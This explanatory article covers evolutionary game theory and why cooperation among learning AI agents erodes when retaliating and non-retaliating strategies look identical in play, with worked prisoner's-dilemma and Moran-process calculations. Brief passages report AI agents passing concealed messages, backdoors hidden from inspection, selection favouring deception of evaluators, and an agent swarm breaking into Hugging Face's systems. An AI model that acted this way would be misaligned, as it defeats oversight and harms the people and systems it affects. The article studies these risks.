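# Stability of cooperation among learning AI agents when strategy variants look identical in play

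## Repeated games, populations of agents, and what "identical in play" means

AI agents that deal with each other repeatedly, such as programs that trade or share computing time for different owners, can sustain cooperation without an outside enforcer because each stands to lose if the other stops cooperating. Evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics, studies whether such cooperation lasts. It tracks how the shares of competing strategies change as successful ones spread. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded the field in the 1970s to explain why animals hold back in fights, and researchers now also apply it to artificial agents.

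In models of cooperation, the threat of retaliation keeps defectors out, but agents never have occasion to retaliate when everyone cooperates. Agents that would retaliate therefore earn the same payoffs and leave the same record as agents that would not. The share of agents that would not retaliate can grow by chance until defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating, a process known as indirect invasion.

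### The reference game

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a conflict between individual and common interest. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives R; if both defect, each receives P. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator receives S. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, so each player receives more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both receive less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

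*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) uses the payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. These payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.75 define the reference game for all the calculations that follow. The payoffs can be read as a donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c = 1 to give its partner a benefit b = 3, as when an agent gives up one unit of computing time to save another agent three. Every player also receives 1 per round regardless of what it does. Mutual cooperation then yields 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, a lone defector gets 3 + 1 = 4, a lone cooperator gets −1 + 1 = 0, and mutual defection yields 1.

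Players have no reason to cooperate if the game is played only once. Repeating it gives them a reason, provided they do not know which round will be the last. If they knew, they would defect in that round, since no retaliation could follow. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. There is no known last round if another round follows each one with probability δ, called the continuation probability. At δ = 0.75, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ) = 4.

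The payoff of strategy A against strategy B is the sum of A's payoffs over all rounds, each weighted by the chance that the round takes place. Multiplying by 1 − δ turns the sum into an average per round:

Π(A, B) = (1 − δ)(π₀ + δπ₁ + δ²π₂ + …)

Here π₀ is A's payoff in the first round against B, π₁ is its payoff in the second, and so on. The normalisation makes repeated-game payoffs comparable with R, S, T and P.

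A strategy specifies a move for every possible history, including those that never occur. Simple strategies can be written as three probabilities of cooperating (y, p, q), where y applies in the first round, p after the partner has cooperated, and q after the partner has defected. In this notation tit-for-tat (TFT), which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, is (1, 1, 0). Always cooperate (ALLC) is (1, 1, 1), and always defect (ALLD) is (0, 0, 0). Their normalised payoffs at δ = 0.75, for the strategy named on the left, are as follows.

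| | against TFT | against ALLC | against ALLD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TFT | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| ALLC | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| ALLD | 1.75 | 4 | 1 |

In the entries for TFT against ALLD, ALLD gets 4 in the first round and 1 in every later one, for an average of 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75. TFT gets 0 in the first round and 1 afterwards, for an average of 0.75. ALLD wins that match, but its 1.75 is well below the 3 that each TFT player earns against another.

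### Stability

A strategy A is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by abandoning it alone, so Π(A, A) ≥ Π(B, A) for every alternative B. TFT is a Nash equilibrium in the reference game. Switching to ALLD would yield 1.75 instead of 3, and alternating between defection and cooperation would yield 4/(1 + δ), about 2.29. Neither deviation is an improvement once δ reaches 1/3, the ratio of cost to benefit in the donation game. ALLC is not a Nash equilibrium, because switching to ALLD would yield 4 instead of 3.

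Evolutionary stability is a stricter condition. It applies to a large population in which nearly everyone plays A, the resident strategy, and a few members play variants. A is an evolutionarily stable strategy if it outperforms every sufficiently rare variant. This means that for each variant B, either A does strictly better than B against residents, Π(A, A) > Π(B, A), or the two tie against residents and A does better against B than B does against itself, Π(A, B) > Π(B, B). A neutrally stable strategy meets the same conditions with the last inequality relaxed to ≥, so a rare variant may do as well as A but never better.

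TFT falls between the two. TFT and ALLC both average 3 per round against themselves and each other, so TFT does not outperform ALLC and cannot be evolutionarily stable. It is still neutrally stable, because any variant that matches TFT's payoff in a TFT population has to cooperate with TFT in every round, so TFT also averages 3 against it, and no strategy can average more than 3 against a copy of itself.

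ALLD also has neutral variants, though the table doesn't include any. Both of the other strategies in the table earn less than 1 against ALLD, but the plan (0, 1, 0), which opens with defection and then copies its partner, always defects against ALLD and against itself, so it earns the same 1. The problem is general. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) reviews the results. Selten and Hammerstein showed in 1984 that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no evolutionarily stable strategy, while Bendor and Swistak found in 1995 that it has infinitely many neutrally stable ones when repetition is likely enough.

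The choice of strategies also affects how much cooperation a model predicts. Two of the three strategies in the table are cooperative, and García and Traulsen call such a set biased. When they simulated a population with every strategy that responds to the partner's last move, cooperation was somewhat less common than with only TFT, ALLC and ALLD. The small table is therefore better for showing a mechanism than for estimating the size of its effect.

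### How shares change

Stability definitions say whether a population stays put. They do not describe how it moves. The usual description is the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes. The term fᵢ is the expected payoff of strategy i against a randomly drawn member of the population, which equals the sum of xⱼ Π(i, j) over all strategies j, and f̄ is the population's average payoff. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when its payoff is below average.

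In a population of 90% TFT and 10% ALLD, TFT earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 2.775, ALLD earns 0.9 × 1.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.675, and the population average is 2.665. ALLD's share therefore changes at a rate of 0.1 × (1.675 − 2.665), or about −0.1 per unit of time. With only these two strategies present, TFT's share grows whenever it is above one sixth, and ALLD takes over if TFT's share starts below that level.

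If the population consists of TFT and ALLC instead, both earn 3 at every mixture, so the bracket is zero and the shares stay where they start, whether TFT makes up 99% of the population or 1%. The equation assumes an infinitely large population without mutation, so any change in the shares has to come from something it leaves out, such as mutation or chance fluctuations in a finite population.

Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) point out in *Collective cooperative intelligence* that the equation also describes how an individual agent learns. The shares of types in a population then correspond to the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. This correspondence applies to idealised learning rules in small games, and real training runs are much noisier.

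### The same record from different strategies

Two TFT players, two ALLC players, or one of each will cooperate in every round. The plans differ only in their third number, the response to a partner's defection, which these matches never use. Mutual cooperation is on-path, meaning it arises when the strategies present play each other, while a partner's defection is off-path. If a partner does defect in round 5, the difference shows in round 6, when TFT defects and ALLC cooperates.

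ALLC is thus a neutral variant of TFT. When the two play each other or copies of themselves, they make the same moves and earn the same payoffs, but they would act differently in situations that do not arise. Such variants become extremely numerous when strategies have longer memories. Robert Axelrod's 1987 simulations, which García and van Veelen describe, encoded each strategy as a string of 70 entries, each fixing a move for some recent history. When both players always cooperate, they use at most ten of those entries. The other 60 or more can take any value without changing a move, so more than a billion billion strategies have identical cooperative records.

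### Two meanings of "undetectable"

A variant can be "undetectable" in the weak sense that watching the population cooperate in ordinary play would never reveal it, or in the strong sense that no test an observer could feasibly run would reveal it. ALLC among TFT players is undetectable only in the weak sense, because one staged defection exposes it.

Some variants are harder to detect. Suppose an agent starts exploiting its partner only after one particular sequence of 20 moves. A tester who knows nothing about the trigger faces 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, and each further move in the trigger doubles that number. If the trigger is long enough, testing cannot detect the variant in practice, though it could in principle.

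*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about language models. A model may respond identically to two states of the world in every context that its training or use supplies, but differently in some other context. Finite testing generally cannot establish exactly which states a production model tells apart. Exact recovery works only in laboratory models with so few possible contexts that researchers can list them all. These theorems concern how models represent the world, so they apply to game strategies only by analogy.

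A variant can spread unopposed if it is invisible in play, because payoffs depend only on the moves players actually make. The stronger condition matters to anyone who wants to prevent the spread. An operator who can easily stage a defection can find the ALLC agents and replace them, but may never find the 20-move trigger.

Security researchers usually have the stronger condition in mind. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists "undetectable threats" among the dangers of systems of interacting AI agents, because cooperation and trust often depend on the ability to notice hostile acts and avoid or punish whoever commits them. The report cites evidence that this ability can fail. AI agents can pass each other concealed messages, and an attacker can use encryption to hide a backdoor (a planted response to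 a secret trigger) even from someone who can inspect the model's internals. These examples involve an adversary who tries to stay hidden, whereas a neutral variant needs no adversary or intent to deceive, since its unused responses never affect what it earns.

### Deployment as evolution

The terms of evolutionary theory have counterparts when companies deploy AI agents. The population is the set of running agents, many of them copies of the same model, each with its prompt, tools and memory. Inheritance is copying: an operator who starts another agent reuses the model's weights and often the prompt. Mutation is any change that introduces a different strategy, such as a rewritten prompt, further training or a model update. Selection happens when users and operators adopt what performs well and drop the rest. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, match the terms in much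 the same way, with a cycle of model improvement as the counterpart of a biological generation.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists this kind of selection as another risk factor. Developers, consumers and regulators affect which dispositions persist when they decide which models to use, copy or ban, and according to the report, competition may favour bad dispositions. For instance, if developers keep the agents that do best relative to others, an agent can succeed by making its rivals worse off. This selection may also run much faster than biological selection, because developers can rewrite and recombine software almost at will.

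Public model repositories already show something like family descent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which existing models developers had adapted to make new ones. Traits changed along these lineages, often in a consistent direction. For example, licences became more permissive, and models shifted from multilingual to English-only. The study used metadata and documentation, so it shows inheritance with modification but provides little evidence of how descendants would behave towards a defecting partner.

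The comparison is loosest for mutation. Genetic mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, as Harris (2026) observes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, whereas an AI system that designs its successor may produce one that barely resembles it after one generation. An updated prompt is a milder case, but someone still makes the change for a purpose. A model of cooperation that draws mutants at random could therefore badly misjudge how often ALLC or ALLD will appear.

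Inheritance among AI agents can involve more than copying. Developers merge several models by averaging their weights, or train one model on the outputs of others. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) found that a model trained on the average of its parents' outputs loses the benefit of having several parents, while a method that keeps each parent's strongest contribution preserves it. Agents can also pass on what they have learned. In simulations by Lo and Zhao, a population recovering from a change in its environment took an average of 145 generations to eliminate 99% of its lost growth under natural selection alone, and 22 when individuals also passed learned improvements to their successors. When agents searched among alternative versions of themselves, even one new version per generation reduced the average to 6.2. These numbers depend on the chosen parameters, including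 a starting share of one in 10,000 for the well-adapted type.

Natural selection acts on realised success, so it cannot favour or remove a hidden variant for a response that never occurs, but people selecting AI agents can. A developer may test how an agent reacts to betrayal before releasing it, and reject the agent on that ground alone. People can also select for the wrong thing. In Harris's model, humans control reproduction by deciding which systems receive computing resources, and if deceiving the evaluators improves a system's chances, evolution favours deception along with real capability. Users may choose an agent for its price or speed, which need not correlate with its payoff in any cooperative game.

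Evolutionary models of mixed human and AI populations typically treat artificial agents as independent individuals. Han, Leibo and colleagues criticise this assumption in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) because agents with a common owner may act in concert. Agents that share a model may do so without any instruction. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) after a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. He argues that when one instance of a model goes wrong in a given context, other instances are likely to go wrong too, though he notes that much about the incident remains unclear. A thousand copies of one model may therefore amount to far fewer than a thousand independent individuals, and a single update can change how all of them would respond to a defection without changing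 their everyday exchanges.

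## How a harmless variant opens the way to defection

A lone ALLD player earns only 1.75 per round among TFT players, which is too little for ALLD to spread, but it earns 4 among ALLC players. If ALLC gradually replaces TFT, defecting eventually earns more than cooperating.

### The invasion threshold

Suppose a share x of the population plays ALLC, the rest play TFT, and ALLD is so rare that cooperators almost never meet it. Every cooperator then earns b − c in each round, plus the 1 that all players receive. An ALLD player never pays c. It collects b from every partner in the first round, which has weight 1 − δ in the average, but only from ALLC partners in the later rounds, which have weight δ. ALLD therefore earns more than the residents if

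b(1 − δ) + bδx > b − c

Subtracting b(1 − δ) from both sides leaves bδx > bδ − c, and dividing by bδ gives the invasion threshold:

x* = 1 − c/(δb)

In the reference game, the threshold share of ALLC players is 1 − 1/(0.75 × 3) = 5/9, or about 0.556. When 50% of the population plays ALLC, a rare defector earns 2.875 and defection declines. When 60% plays ALLC, the defector earns 3.1 and defection spreads.

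Longer interactions raise the threshold, but only up to a point:

| Continuation probability δ | Expected rounds | Invasion threshold x* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.333 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.630 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.663 |
| approaching 1 | unlimited | 0.667 |

The ceiling is 2/3 because TFT's punishment can at best hold a defector to 1 per round. However long the match lasts, ALLD still gets 4 per round from ALLC, so its average payoff reaches 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, when two thirds of its partners are ALLC. A higher ratio of benefit to cost helps more than a longer match. With b = 10 and c = 1, the threshold at δ = 0.75 is 0.867.

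Above the threshold, cooperation can survive a first wave of defectors because TFT earns 0.75 against ALLD, while ALLC earns 0. If t is the share of TFT and d the share of ALLD, TFT's payoff exceeds the population average by d(1.5t − 0.25). Under the replicator equation, TFT's share therefore grows whenever defectors are present and that share is above one sixth, however many ALLC players there are.

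In the infinite-population model, if a trace of ALLD enters a population of 70% ALLC and 30% TFT, the defectors multiply until they make up about 19% of the population. They deplete ALLC along the way, then disappear because too few ALLC players remain to exploit, leaving about 68% TFT and 32% ALLC. Defection becomes profitable once ALLC makes up 55.6% of the population, but a few defectors can destroy cooperation for good only if ALLC starts above five sixths (83.3%), where TFT is too scarce to recover and ALLD takes over completely. In a finite population, chance can produce either outcome when ALLC starts between these two shares.

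### Early objections to TFT

Tit for tat (TFT) became famous by winning a computer tournament that Robert Axelrod described in 1984. Game theorists submitted programs, and each pair played 200 rounds. Also in 1984, Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein published a short commentary on gaps in "the logic of 'tit for tat'". TFT ties with ALLC, the strategy that always cooperates, and this tie is enough to keep TFT from being evolutionarily stable.

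The same reasoning covers every strategy that does not randomise. When such a strategy plays against a copy of itself, the game follows one sequence of moves, and no other history occurs. A variant that changes only the response to one of those other histories therefore ties with the original. The tie alone does no damage, because everyone still cooperates.

Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed in *Nature* in 1987 how a second variant can break the tie between TFT and a neutral variant. In their argument, the neutral variant is tit-for-two-tats, which is neutral because it retaliates only after two defections in a row. The second variant is suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner.

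When TFT meets suspicious tit-for-tat, the two take turns defecting. TFT gets 0 in the first round, when it cooperates, and 4 in the second, when it retaliates just as its partner switches to cooperation. This pattern repeats, giving TFT an average of 4δ/(1 + δ), or 1.71 at δ = 0.75. Tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate against the opening defection, so it gets 0 in the first round and 3 in every later one, for an average of 0.75 × 3 = 2.25.

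In all other matches among these strategies, TFT and tit-for-two-tats earn the same. Even a small share of suspicious tit-for-tat therefore gives tit-for-two-tats an advantage of 0.54 times that share. Suspicious tit-for-tat cannot spread among TFT players by itself, since it earns only 2.29 against them. But if mutation keeps reintroducing it, selection will favour tit-for-two-tats over TFT.

Suspicious tit-for-tat earns 3.25 against tit-for-two-tats because its first defection goes unpunished. Once tit-for-two-tats makes up more than about 74% of the population, suspicious tit-for-tat earns more than the residents and also begins to spread. Boyd and Lorberbaum concluded that no strategy without randomisation can withstand every combination of variants if future rounds are likely enough.

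Their mechanism requires both variants to be present at the same time. In the path through ALLC, however, ALLC can spread while there are no defectors in the population, and ALLD can arrive much later.

### Robustness against indirect invasions

Neutral stability allows both harmless and dangerous ties between strategies. If agents differ only in a label that no other agent reads, the mix of labels can drift without changing what any strategy earns. Tit-for-tat (TFT) and always-cooperate (ALLC) also tie when no one defects, but drift from TFT toward ALLC increases what a defector would earn.

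*Robustness against indirect invasions* (van Veelen, 2012) introduced a test for whether harmless variants can open the way to a successful invader. A strategy passes if no chain of neutral variants starting from it leads to a strategy that another variant can beat. Each variant in the chain must tie with the one before it, both when it is rare and when it has become common. Tit-for-tat (TFT) fails because unconditional cooperation (ALLC) is one neutral step away and loses to unconditional defection (ALLD).

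If a strategy passes, it forms a set with all the variants linked to it by chains of ties, and that set is stable as a whole. The population may drift within the set, but under the replicator equation it returns after any small push outside. Such a set would be good enough for most practical purposes, because an operator would not care which member the agents played if all of them kept defectors out.

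The repeated prisoner's dilemma has no such strategy when δ is high enough. Van Veelen (2007), in *Evolution of Strategies in Repeated Games with Discounting*, stated an early version of this result, and García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, gave the general theorem. In repeated games where individual and collective interests conflict and the continuation probability is large enough, every equilibrium has a neutral variant that can drift into the population and give a second variant an advantage. This includes equilibria in which a finite number of strategies coexist.

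The proof is short for the prisoner's dilemma when the resident is a single strategy, S, that does not randomise. Two copies of S make the same move as each other in every round, because both follow the same plan and see the same history. So either both cooperate in at least one round or both defect in all of them.

Suppose first that players of S cooperate with each other in some rounds. A variant can make the moves S would make against a copy of itself, whatever its partner does. If S is TFT, this variant is ALLC. The variant plays exactly like S against both S and itself, so it is neutral, but it cannot punish defection. Once it has taken over, ALLD gains c in every round in which the residents cooperate and loses nothing in the others. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) uses this kind of construction.

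If two copies of S always defect, the way out leads through a variant that would reward cooperation.

### Defection is unstable too

ALLD seems safe if the only alternatives are TFT and ALLC. But suspicious tit-for-tat, the plan (0, 1, 0), is a neutral variant of ALLD. The two differ only in how they respond to a partner who cooperates, and no one cooperates in a population of defectors.

Suppose drift has carried suspicious tit-for-tat through the whole population. A newcomer then appears with a strategy called cooperate-tit-for-tat in the literature, which cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. It gets 0 in the first round, but its cooperation triggers the partner's, and both cooperate from the second round on. The newcomer averages 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, while the residents earn 1 among themselves. The newcomer's cooperation lowers its average payoff by c and the partner's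 raises it by δb, so the newcomer can invade whenever δ exceeds c/b, which is 1/3 in the reference game.

In a mixture of ALLD and suspicious tit-for-tat, cooperate-tit-for-tat earns more than the residents once suspicious tit-for-tat exceeds about 26% of the population. Against ALLD it earns 0.5625, because it cooperates for two rounds before it starts to defect. The 26% threshold is less than half the share that a neutral variant must reach by drift on the way from TFT to ALLD.

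Cooperate-tit-for-tat does not take over completely either, because suspicious tit-for-tat earns 3.25 against it by defecting once without retaliation. With only these two strategies present, the population settles at about five sixths cooperate-tit-for-tat. The average payoff is then 2.875, close to the 3 that full cooperation would give.

The strategies included in a model therefore affect which outcomes appear stable. With only TFT, ALLC and ALLD, defection meets the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy, but it no longer does once the model also includes one neutral variant and one cooperative newcomer. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), which studies a version of the game in which players take turns, found cooperative equilibria that remained stable even with mutation. The paper attributes part of that stability to its restricted set of strategies.

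### How often simulations follow this route

The theorem proves that a path out of every equilibrium exists, but not that a population would ever find it. The two variants might be such a tiny fraction of all possible strategies that populations in practice change by other routes, or hardly ever. Van Veelen and Garcia (2010) raised this doubt about their own result in *In and Out of Equilibrium* and ran simulations to address it.

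*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* represents each agent's strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a list of states. Each state specifies a move and which state comes next after the partner cooperates or defects. TFT needs two states and ALLC needs one. García and van Veelen put no limit on the number of states, and such automata can approximate any deterministic strategy as closely as one likes.

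The simulated population starts with ALLD. In each generation, the agents pair up at random and play the reference game. An agent's chance of being copied into the next generation is proportional to its payoff. Each copy then mutates with a probability of one in 10,000. A mutation adds a state, deletes one, changes the move in a state, or redirects an arrow. In runs with 512 and 1,024 agents, the average payoff rose and fell as the population alternated between cooperation and defection.

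It is harder to tell why an equilibrium ended than to see that it did, because new variants appear all the time and most of them vanish. García and van Veelen rank strategies by their share of the population and count how many of the largest are needed to reach 90%. If TFT alone accounts for 93%, the population is at TFT, whatever makes up the other 7%. If the largest strategy has 65% and the next has 30%, the population is a mixture of two.

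As the population moves from one such category to another, a program checks whether each new variant was neutral, advantageous or disadvantageous. An indirect invasion is a sequence that starts at an equilibrium, passes through one or more neutral variants and ends with an advantageous one. If a disadvantageous variant spreads by chance, the departure from equilibrium is not counted as an indirect invasion. A separate program finds the best possible reply to each automaton to establish whether the automaton was an equilibrium.

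With more than 500 individuals, indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of the transitions, and with 1,000 the share reached up to 100%. Population size matters because selection is noisier in small populations, where a strategy that earns less than the residents can still take over by chance. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, likewise report that in reasonably large populations all transitions out of equilibrium are indirect invasions.

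These percentages depend partly on the 90% rule. A much stricter rule would count every short-lived mutant as a departure from equilibrium, and a much looser one would miss mixed populations. The automatic equilibrium check also works only for single strategies, so it leaves mixtures unclassified. Still, the figures are enough to settle the doubt about rarity, at least for this way of generating variants.

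The mutation process also helps explain why the populations follow this path so easily. If a mutation redirects the arrow in TFT that leads from cooperation to retaliation, the automaton always cooperates. A second mutation, which changes the move in its starting state, turns it into ALLD. The reverse path is longer because the one-state version of ALLD must gain a second state and an arrow that leads to it.

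The theorem places no limit on memory or computing power, so it also applies to more intelligent strategies. Elaborate strategies can also lose responses that go unused in play, and *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that sophistication by itself may do little to stop the cycles.

### When complexity has a price

The argument so far relies on strategies earning exactly equal payoffs, which is unlikely in practice. Remembering what a partner did and preparing a response takes some effort. If that effort lowers the payoff of more complex strategies, TFT and ALLC no longer earn the same, and the population doesn't drift between them.

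This objection is correct about the tie, but the penalty for extra states favours ALLC, the strategy that defectors can exploit. Van Veelen and García subtract a small amount k from an automaton's payoff for each of its states. In a TFT population, TFT earns 3 − 2k and ALLC earns 3 − k. ALLC no longer needs luck to spread, because selection favours it for dropping a punishment that nobody uses. Similarly, a prompt instruction about how to answer a defection adds to the text that a language model processes on every call, and an operator who cuts unused instructions to save money may well remove it.

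An equilibrium strategy in this setting cannot have unused states, because a variant without them would do better. It must punish using states that it also passes through in ordinary play. Van Veelen and García show that every neutrally stable strategy must therefore defect in the first round. One such strategy defects once, then cooperates as long as its partner does, and starts over after a defection. In the reference game, it earns 2.5 per round against itself, before costs, while a partner that defects at every opportunity earns only 2.29.

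Players must go through an initial defection before they cooperate, and the resident strategy punishes a later defection by making them go through it again. A variant with the same two states can skip this restart and keep cooperating. It has the same complexity cost as the resident, plays identically against it, and earns the same payoff. If the variant spreads, ALLD averages 3.25 against it. Complexity costs therefore remove TFT as an equilibrium without making the cooperative strategies that replace it robust.

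ALLD benefits most from a penalty on complexity. With any such penalty, however small, its one-state version is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. In the reference game, a single invading strategy would need to make up at least one sixth of the population to overcome it, and slightly more as the penalty k rises. Suspicious tit-for-tat has two states, so its payoff is now lower than ALLD's and it can no longer spread by neutral drift.

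Van Veelen and García ran simulations with costs of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 per state and with no cost, using the payoffs of the reference game at different continuation probabilities. As the cost fell, average cooperation rose and approached the level without costs, whereas this analysis, taken literally, predicts that cooperation disappears as soon as k is above zero. Cooperation persisted because a variant at a disadvantage of 0.001 is almost neutral. It can still spread by chance through a population of moderate size, so in practice the population can still move out of defection.

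Small differences in payoff affect selection more strongly in larger populations. In runs with a fixed cost of 0.01 and a continuation probability of 0.85, cooperation declined as the population grew, because selection more effectively removed the slightly higher-cost variants that lead out of ALLD. The journal version, *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019), concludes that average cooperation can lie anywhere between zero and the level without costs, depending on the cost and population size.

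This dependence helps to reconcile two older results about games that continue indefinitely. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson found in 1992 that stable strategies must end up cooperating fully, while Oscar Volij found in 2002 that only ALLD is stable. Both judged a variant first by its payoff against the residents. Binmore and Samuelson then considered its payoff against itself before its complexity, while Volij considered complexity next. The simulations come closer to Binmore and Samuelson's prediction when costs are low and populations are small, and closer to Volij's when both are high. Even when costs approach zero, cooperation stays below 100%, because strategies that cooperate only some of the time can also protect themselves with punishments they never carry out.

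### Temporary strategies and lasting cooperation

The theorem shows that no strategy lasts forever, whether it cooperates or defects, but it doesn't prove that cooperation is doomed. How common cooperation is depends on how long cooperative and defecting spells last. If cooperative spells lasted 9,000 generations on average and defecting ones 1,000, the population would cooperate about 90% of the time, although every cooperative strategy in it would eventually fall.

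Van Veelen and Garcia (2010) expect the population on average to be "(somewhat) reciprocal and (reasonably) cooperative", because defectors invade indirectly, entering only after the population has lost its capacity to retaliate. Cooperation has some protection until then.

Graser and colleagues show that cooperation can increase even when every equilibrium remains open to indirect invasion. They let agents leave a partner after any round and find a new one, who knows nothing about their past. This rules out any equilibrium in which everyone cooperates from the first round, since an agent could defect, leave and do the same to the next partner. In equilibria with cooperation, agents instead begin each new partnership with one or more defections. Drift can still produce a variant that no longer leaves defectors, just as ALLC no longer retaliates, and this makes exploitation possible.

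Yet in simulations with 100 agents, average cooperation was 42% higher when agents could leave than when they couldn't. That figure depends on the range of benefits and continuation probabilities that Graser and colleagues averaged over, but cooperation was at least as high with the option to leave in every combination they tried. In the most favourable combination, cooperation averaged 78.5%.

Populations escape mutual defection more easily when agents can leave their partners. A strategy that defects once and then leaves is a neutral variant in a population of defectors. If it takes over, a newcomer can defect in the first round, stay, and cooperate from then on if its partner has stayed too. The newcomer never has to cooperate with a defector to find out whether its partner will reciprocate. This path works at any continuation probability δ, whereas the path through suspicious tit-for-tat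 requires δ above c/b.

The balance between cooperation and defection thus depends on which variants appear and how quickly a neutral one can drift past its threshold. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly concludes that, in research on artificial agents, how agents come up with new strategies matters more for the level of cooperation than how sophisticated those strategies are.

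## How often drift reaches the danger point in a finite population

In a finite population, chance determines which of two equally successful agents gets copied, so the share of ALLC among TFT players drifts. Fairly simple mathematics is enough to calculate how often it drifts past 5/9, the invasion threshold of the reference game.

### The Moran process

The usual model is the Moran process, named after the statistician Patrick Moran. It keeps the number of agents fixed at N and replaces one agent at a time. García and Traulsen describe a version with these steps:

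1. Every agent earns a payoff π from games with the others.
2. One agent reproduces. Its chance of being chosen is proportional to its fitness, for example exp(βπ), where β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0, payoffs make no difference.
3. The offspring has its parent's strategy with probability 1 − μ and a random strategy with probability μ, the mutation rate.
4. The offspring replaces an agent drawn at random.

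N such steps make one generation, which is long enough to replace each agent once on average.

Suppose that i of the N agents play ALLC, the rest play TFT, and no mutations occur. The number of ALLC agents rises by one if an ALLC agent's offspring replaces a TFT agent, which happens with probability (i/N) × (N − i)/N. It falls by one if a TFT agent's offspring replaces an ALLC agent, which has the same probability. The number of ALLC agents therefore fluctuates, but its expected value stays at i.

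Without mutation, the process must end with either no ALLC agents or N of them. If a single ALLC agent takes over with probability ρ, the expected final number of ALLC agents is ρN. The expected number never changes, so ρN must equal the starting number, 1, which gives ρ = 1/N.

The chance of reaching any smaller number k can be found the same way. If we stop the process when ALLC has either k copies or none, the expected number of copies at that point is k times the chance of reaching k. This must again equal 1, so the chance is 1/k. A variant that starts with i copies reaches k with probability i/k. *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (Altrock, Traulsen and Galla, 2012) gives the general equations, which also cover variants with a payoff advantage or disadvantage.

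With N = 100, the 55.6% threshold means 56 copies, so one new ALLC agent has a 1 in 56 chance of producing enough descendants to make defection profitable. (Counting exactly who meets whom among 100 agents lowers the threshold to 55 copies.) The agent's chance of reaching 84 copies is 1 in 84. In the infinite-population model, a few defectors can end cooperation for good when ALLC reaches that share of the population.

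### The rate of crossings

A larger population makes each variant less likely to reach the threshold, but it also produces more variants. If each agent turns from TFT to ALLC with probability μ per generation, Nμ new variants appear in each generation, and each reaches the threshold of x*N copies with probability 1/(x*N). The rate of crossings is therefore

Nμ × 1/(x*N) = μ/x*

The rate at which drift reaches the danger point does not depend on population size. In the reference game it is 1.8μ per generation, where μ is the mutation rate. If μ is one in 10,000, drift reaches the danger point about once every 5,600 generations, which is about 15 years if a generation lasts a day, or less than eight months if it lasts an hour.

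The time a successful variant takes to reach the threshold does increase with population size, averaging about N[1 + ((1 − x*)/x*) ln(1 − x*)] generations, or 0.35N in the reference game. The table shows both effects for μ = 0.0001.

| Agents | Chance that a new variant reaches the threshold | New variants per generation | Generations a successful variant needs | Mean generations until the first crossing |
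| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 56 | 0.01 | 35 | 5,600 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 556 | 0.1 | 350 | 5,700 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,556 | 1 | 3,500 | 6,600 |

These figures are calculated rather than observed. They assume that TFT and ALLC earn exactly the same, which is true only if there are no defectors and no one makes mistakes. They also assume that any agent can meet or replace any other, that each agent changes its strategy independently, and that ALLC agents never turn back into TFT agents.

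The formula μ/x* also treats each variant's descendants separately. That works while variants are rare, but with 10,000 agents a new variant appears every generation, and the descendants of different variants overlap. The last column accounts for this overlap. In an infinitely large population, the first crossing would take 8,100 generations, because mutation alone would carry the ALLC share to 5/9. If ALLC agents turned back into TFT agents at the same rate, then in a very large population mutation would keep the ALLC share near one half, just below the threshold.

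Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, ran simulations with 1,024 agents, each with a separate gene for its chance of cooperating after each combination of moves in the previous round. In cooperating populations, the gene for the response to mutual defection drifted because the response was unused. When defectors invaded, the response affected payoffs again and the gene returned to a useful value.

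### Cycles of cooperation and defection

After drift reaches the threshold, cooperation ends only if a defector appears while ALLC is common and does not die out by chance. To estimate how the whole sequence plays out, one can assume that mutations are so rare that the population almost always consists of a single strategy. Then only the probabilities that one strategy replaces another matter. For the reference game with N = 20 and β = 1, these probabilities are as follows.

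| Resident | Mutant | Chance that the mutant takes over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TFT | ALLC | 5% |
| TFT | ALLD | 0.002% |
| ALLC | ALLD | 69% |
| ALLC | TFT | 5% |
| ALLD | TFT | 6.2% |
| ALLD | ALLC | almost 0 |

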